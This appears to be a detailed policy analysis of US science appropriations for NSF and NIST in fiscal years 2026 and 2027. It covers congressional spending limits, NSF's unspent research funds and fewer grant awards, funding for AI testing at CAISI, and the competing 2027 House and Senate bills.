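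In the final statement, Congress added a requirement that NSF distribute R&RA money equitably and not cut any research directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. For the social science directorate, that means a minimum of about $276 million, compared with the $94 million the president requested. In its report, the Senate had asked for the directorate's full 2024 funding, a request that is compatible with the new limit and may still apply. Without the limit, NSF could have spent all of its level R&RA funding and still carried out much of the president's plan by moving money between fields. The limit does not protect the education directorate, which has a separate account that Congress cut by 20%.

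Congress added further restrictions to prevent the administration from changing the budget after the fact. Federal Budget IQ lists several that cover every agency in the CJS bill:

- Agencies must send Congress a spending plan within 45 days of the law's enactment.
- They must give 45 days' notice of layoffs.
- They may not cut or redirect money for a program listed in the statement without the appropriations committees' approval.

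The law also stops NSF, the Commerce Department, NASA and the Energy Department from changing how they reimburse universities for indirect costs, such as maintaining laboratories and equipment. NSF had tried to cap those payments in 2025, and Zhang reports that the courts had so far rejected the caps. A cap would have reduced what universities received from each grant without changing NSF's budget.

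Congress did less about canceled grants, an issue that had divided the Senate committee in July. Zhang describes a limit on the reasons the Energy Department can give for terminating grants but mentions no similar limit for NSF. The White House had also said that it planned to break up one of NSF's largest research centers, the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Lawmakers responded in the statement by telling NSF to report on how it intends to manage its research centers and major facilities.

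### The money for AI

An amount in the AI provisions changed between the committee report and the final statement. These provisions concern the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of NIST that tests advanced AI models and works with companies on standards. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

*Senate Report 119-44*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's July 2025 report on its CJS bill, provided $6 million for CAISI. It also asked NIST to prioritize testing whether AI systems could contribute to large-scale catastrophic harm.

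The January statement replaced that amount with two others. NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, and it may use "up to" $10 million, apparently from the $55 million, to expand its AI work through CAISI. Federal Budget IQ quotes both passages.

The $55 million is a minimum, equal to about 6.5% of the money for NIST's own laboratories and standards work, while the $10 million for CAISI is a maximum. That maximum is $4 million more than the Senate committee proposed, but NIST could give CAISI less, or even nothing, without breaking that instruction. It would therefore be wrong to describe the result as an increase in CAISI's budget from $6 million to $10 million.

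The request for tests of catastrophic harm seems to remain in effect under the rule for earlier reports, since the passages that Federal Budget IQ quotes neither repeat nor withdraw it. But the request doesn't specify an amount, so NIST can decide how much of its AI money to spend on such tests.

NSF received a more definite instruction on AI computing. The final agreement keeps the $30 million that the Senate report had set aside for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. That is about 0.4% of R&RA, a modest commitment for an agency that had described AI as one of its main priorities.

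Most of NSF's AI research has no comparable protection. The Democratic summary lists AI as a subject the $7.18 billion research account will support, but gives no amount. Neither COSSA nor Federal Budget IQ reports a separate sum for interpretability research, which studies how AI systems arrive at their outputs. NSF can fund that work from its general research money, and the House report's instruction to favor AI gives it a reason to do so, but these descriptions of the agreement mention no required level of spending. The limit on cuts to directorates helps indirectly by preserving most of the computing directorate's budget.

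In April 2026 a group of House members asked for 2027 funding for NIST and CAISI in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy advocacy group. They argued that NIST's expertise in measurement made it well suited to lead the government's work on AI, and that the money would support the administration's own AI Action Plan. In its draft *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee also presented AI as a matter of competitiveness, and listed it with quantum science and weather and climate research as fields it wanted NSF, NIST and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to pursue.

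## Whether the money was spent, and the repeat of the dispute for 2027

NSF ended fiscal year 2026 with more than $1 billion of its research money unspent, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026), although Congress had kept the research account level. NSF also planned deeper cuts to most of its research directorates than Congress had said it would accept. By then the administration had asked for nearly the same cuts again for 2027, and in early December 2026 Congress still had not agreed on that year's budget.

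### How an appropriation becomes a grant

An appropriation sets the most an agency may spend. Before the money reaches researchers, OMB apportions it, releasing it to the agency in stages or for particular purposes. The agency then divides it among its offices. NSF obligates money when it signs a grant or contract, and universities draw the cash as they do the work, often over several years.

A program can shrink at any of these steps even if Congress doesn't cut its funding. Delay is one cause, because program managers hesitate to recommend proposals before they know their budgets. In 2026, some NSF units learned theirs only in mid-June, five months after Congress had approved the money. The journal Science obtained the internal memo that reports this, and *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* quotes it. An agency can also cancel grants it has already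 made, as NSF did in 2025.

The number of grants an agency can start also depends on how it pays for them. NSF can commit the whole cost of a grant at the start or commit one year at a time. Suppose it has $10 million, and each grant costs $200,000 a year for five years. It can start 50 grants by paying for the first year of each, or 10 by paying for all five years. Either way it uses the full $10 million, but the 50 grants would need more money from later budgets.

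The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president delay spending for a few reasons, such as preparing for contingencies, but not because he dislikes a program. He needs Congress's approval to cancel the spending. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviews suspected violations. Slow grantmaking at NSF is hard to challenge under the act because the agency has two years to spend its research appropriation. Its 2026 money remains available until 30 September 2027.

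### Which of the Senate's controls survived

In its July 2025 report, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and NSF had "failed to provide substantive spending plans" for 2025, although the law required them. The committee responded by reducing the three agencies' authority to transfer money. It is unclear whether the negotiators kept that penalty in January 2026. The fate of the other controls is easier to trace:

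- The 45-day deadline for spending plans, which the three agencies had failed to meet, survived.
- The committee wanted 90 days' written notice of layoffs, and the negotiators halved it.
- Under the Senate bill, an agency had to give 30 days' notice before moving more than $500,000 or 5% of a program's money, whichever was less. The final agreement also requires the appropriations committees' approval for cuts to listed programs.
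- The Senate bill had a new provision on indirect costs, and the final law froze the rules for them.
- The $175 million for the manufacturing centers is in the text of the law, which the Congressional Record prints. The Senate's ban on planning for fewer centers was only a direction in its report, though the final agreement also protects their number.

AERA's *FY 2026 Appropriations Packages Advanced for Federal Education Research Agencies* notes that the 5% limit on cuts to NSF's research directorates is in the explanatory statement. The limit therefore lacks the force of the law's text. Agencies usually follow such directions because they depend on the same committees for next year's money. That incentive is weaker when the administration wants the agency to have less money.

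The statement also set amounts for education programs that NSF has since closed to applicants or merged. AERA's examples include $8 million for a graduate education program that NSF has archived and $55 million for informal science learning, which NSF has merged into a broader competition.

### How much NSF spent

The most detailed figures come from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants.

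| Date in 2026 | Awards so far | Money obligated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 613 | About a third of the usual amount | About five times as many awards by this point in 2021–2024 |
| 17 September | 6,200 | $6.3 billion | 8,600 awards and $8.1 billion a year earlier |
| 30 September | 6,218 | $6.4 billion | 8,647 awards and $8.3 billion in 2025 |

The April figures come from APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026), and the 17 September figures from Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026). NSF made about 90% of the year's awards after mid-April, then almost stopped two weeks before the year ended. It made 28% fewer awards than in 2025 and 43% fewer than the 10,937 it made in 2024. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reported that, within the physical sciences, awards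 fell most in astronomy and materials science and less in physics.

The 43-day shutdown and the wait for a full-year budget help explain NSF's slow start, but not why it never caught up. NIH went through the same shutdown and also started slowly, yet it spent its entire external research budget of about $34 billion.

Larger grants account for only a small part of the drop in awards. NSF obligated 23% less money than in 2025 and made 28% fewer awards, so the average award rose about 7%, from $960,000 to $1.03 million. If NSF had kept the average at its 2025 level, the number of awards would still have fallen by about 23%.

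The New York Times estimated the unspent money at $1.4 billion, about one-fifth of NSF's main research budget, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). An OMB apportionment approved in August projected that NSF would carry $1.7 billion of research money into 2027. The higher figure fits the Grant Witness data if those data cover both research and education, as the 2025 total suggests. Congress gave the two accounts $8.11 billion for 2026, and subtracting Grant Witness's $6.4 billion leaves $1.7 billion.

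The administration seems to have changed its plans during the year. In its April budget appendix, the White House (2026) expected NSF to obligate about $7.3 billion from the research account in 2026 and carry nothing over. Four months later, OMB expected a large balance to remain.

### Where the research money went

NSF also moved money between fields. Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, compared its 2026 plan with 2024, when Congress gave the research account the same amount. The table shows the changes reported by Widder (2026) in *IMHO* beside those the president had requested for 2026. The figure for the last two directorates is an estimate based on Widder's total.

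| Directorate | NSF's 2026 plan, change from 2024 | President's 2026 request, change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships | +46% | −43% |
| Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences | −40% | −68% |
| Biological Sciences | −27% | −72% |
| Geosciences, without polar programs | −22% | −63% |
| Engineering | −17% | −75% |
| Computing and physical sciences, combined | about −7% | −66% |

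The six older research directorates lost $860 million between them, and Widder found that all six cuts exceeded the 5% limit. For geosciences, that finding depends on whether polar programs are counted. Widder leaves them out, but they received more money, so the directorate's cut would be smaller if NSF included them. The cuts to biology and the social sciences exceed the limit by any method. The White House's April appendix estimated $598 million for biology in 2026, 24% less than in 2024, more than two months before the public learned of the cut.

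Researchers heard about the cuts in June, when Science reported that NSF was reducing hundreds of programs by 20% to 30% or more. Staff received a memo with instructions to withdraw award recommendations already in the queue and not to tell the applicants. Unnamed sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative for independent research teams, according to Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets*. The technology directorate runs X-Labs, which would pay each team $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts outside the usual grant rules. But that directorate gained only $283 million in the 2026 plan, a third of what the other six directorates lost. Most of the remaining money went to polar programs, support costs and a budget line for activities that span several fields.

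### NSF's explanation and the criticism

NSF spokesperson Mike England told The New York Times that the agency had carried funds over for priorities "aligned with broader administration initiatives". Nature had reported earlier that NSF was keeping about $1 billion for the Grand Research Challenges, a program of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

In August NSF announced 12 new funding competitions worth more than $1.5 billion for basic and practical research. Brian Stone, who was then performing the director's duties, defended the wider changes in a September letter, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026). He wrote that NSF was consolidating its competitions and giving each a clearer purpose, so that discovery research would no longer have to address later-stage development. If the new competitions lead to awards in 2027, some of the delayed money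 will still reach researchers, but they may be different researchers, and a laboratory that loses its staff in the meantime cannot easily rehire them.

Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told Quinn that the shortfall meant "fewer scientists doing less science". Another co-founder, Noam Ross, argued that NIH's better record showed the value of restraints in appropriations bills. The comparison gives his argument some support, but the two agencies also have different spending deadlines. Most NIH money expires at the end of the fiscal year, so NIH could not have saved it for later priorities as NSF did.

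Staff losses probably slowed the work too. Widder (2026) reports in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that NSF has lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025, and Congress cut its staffing account by a fifth. England's statement suggests that a staff shortage was not the main reason, since NSF chose to carry the money over. Some delays may also have been selective. In May, Garisto (2026) reported in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* that NSF might be limiting grants to certain universities, for unclear reasons.

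The agency has few permanent leaders to answer for these choices. The White House fired the entire National Science Board, NSF's governing body, in April 2026. *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the acting director and chief of staff plan to leave by the end of the year. In November, Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, canceled a vote on Jim O'Neill, the president's nominee for director. Cassidy objected to O'Neill's record at the Centers for Disease Control, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

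NIST's spending is harder to follow from outside because grant counts are a poor measure of work in its own laboratories. Congress also set no deadline for spending the money in NIST's three accounts, so funds left over in September 2026 did not expire. Apart from earmarks, NIST had considerable discretion over its laboratory money. The most visible plan to reorganize the laboratories came in the next budget request.

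### The request for 2027

On 3 April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $4.0 billion for NSF, 54% less than the 2026 law provided. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) came less than three months after Congress rejected almost the same cut. The administration also asked for $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker, which it counted separately from NSF's budget. Including that money would reduce the cut to about 44%, but none of it would pay for research grants.

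Much of the plan repeated the previous year's. Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that engineering would lose 75%, biology 72% and the physical sciences 67%, this time compared with 2025. NSF would again fold the education account into the research account. It expected to make 2,900 competitive awards, down from 7,400 in 2025. Widder calculates that the success rate for grants would fall from 19% to 7%.

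The administration now wanted to close the social science directorate, keeping only the statistics center and some grants that matched its priorities. It also proposed cutting AI research by 32% and quantum research by 37%, after sparing both in its 2026 request. NSF said both fields were still of the highest strategic importance.

The request also showed that NSF had advanced only the Giant Magellan Telescope to final design, although Congress had told it to advance the Thirty Meter Telescope as well.

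For NIST the administration requested $853 million. The White House called this a cut of $993 million, or 54%, but APS News pointed out that the comparison included $662 million in earmarks for 2026. Without them the cut is $331 million, or 28%, the same percentage as a year earlier:

- $175 million from Industrial Technology Services, which matches the entire budget of the manufacturing centers;
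- $115 million from the laboratory account;
- $41 million from construction.

The White House thus made the proposed cut look almost twice as large as it was for NIST's own programs. The administration also wanted to regroup the laboratory programs into funding lines such as measurement and standards, advanced manufacturing, fire research and neutron research, which would make it harder to compare individual programs with earlier years.

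### The 2027 bills and the December deadline

The House committee approved its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May. The bill again proposed $7.0 billion for NSF and folded education into the research account. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) describes the cut as $1.5 billion, or 20%. A 20% cut from $8.75 billion is correct, but it amounts to $1.75 billion. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) warns that the merger would hide a large cut to research, as it would have the year before.

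NSF's cut would again be far larger than the bill's overall cut. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, total spending would fall by $670 million, so other agencies would together gain more than $1 billion.

Senate appropriators took six months longer, releasing a draft on 12 November with a modest increase for NSF (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The draft has less standing than the July 2025 bill, which the committee had amended and approved, because it is still marked "in preparation for markup" (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

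| $ billion | 2026 law | 2027 request | House committee | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 8.75 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.83 |
| NIST | 1.18 without earmarks | 0.85 | about 1.0 | 1.1 |

Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) describes the House amount for NIST as a $160 million cut, which is correct only if one excludes the 2026 earmarks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the draft, lists $1.1 billion for NIST without mentioning earmarks. Even if the whole amount is for NIST itself, it would be slightly less than in 2026.

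The Senate draft also responds to NSF's conduct in 2026. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an advocacy group's analysis, finds that the accompanying language does the following:

- rejects the closure of the social science directorate;
- notes that the administration did not comply with the limit on directorate cuts;
- sets requirements for announcing funding competitions on time;
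- keeps the indirect cost rates that universities had negotiated by 2024.

The House language does not mention the social science directorate. But the Senate has again put these instructions in an explanatory document, the same kind that contained the 5% limit. It chose a stronger method for grants to state and local police. The Senate Appropriations Committee says in its explanatory statement that it wrote a provision into the bill to make the Justice Department distribute those grants on time.

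A continuing resolution funds the agencies until 11 December 2026. AIP reports that a block on an OMB rule about federal grants also depends on that resolution. The Senate drafts would not renew the block, but they would fix indirect cost rates, which would make it harder for OMB to impose lower ones.

NSF's unspent money may complicate the negotiations. If $1.7 billion carried over from 2026, it would almost cover the House's proposed cut for one year. Supporters of that cut could argue that NSF doesn't need the full Senate amount, even though Congress meant the agency to spend the money on research in 2026. If the talks run into January, Democrats will take control of the Senate before the talks end.
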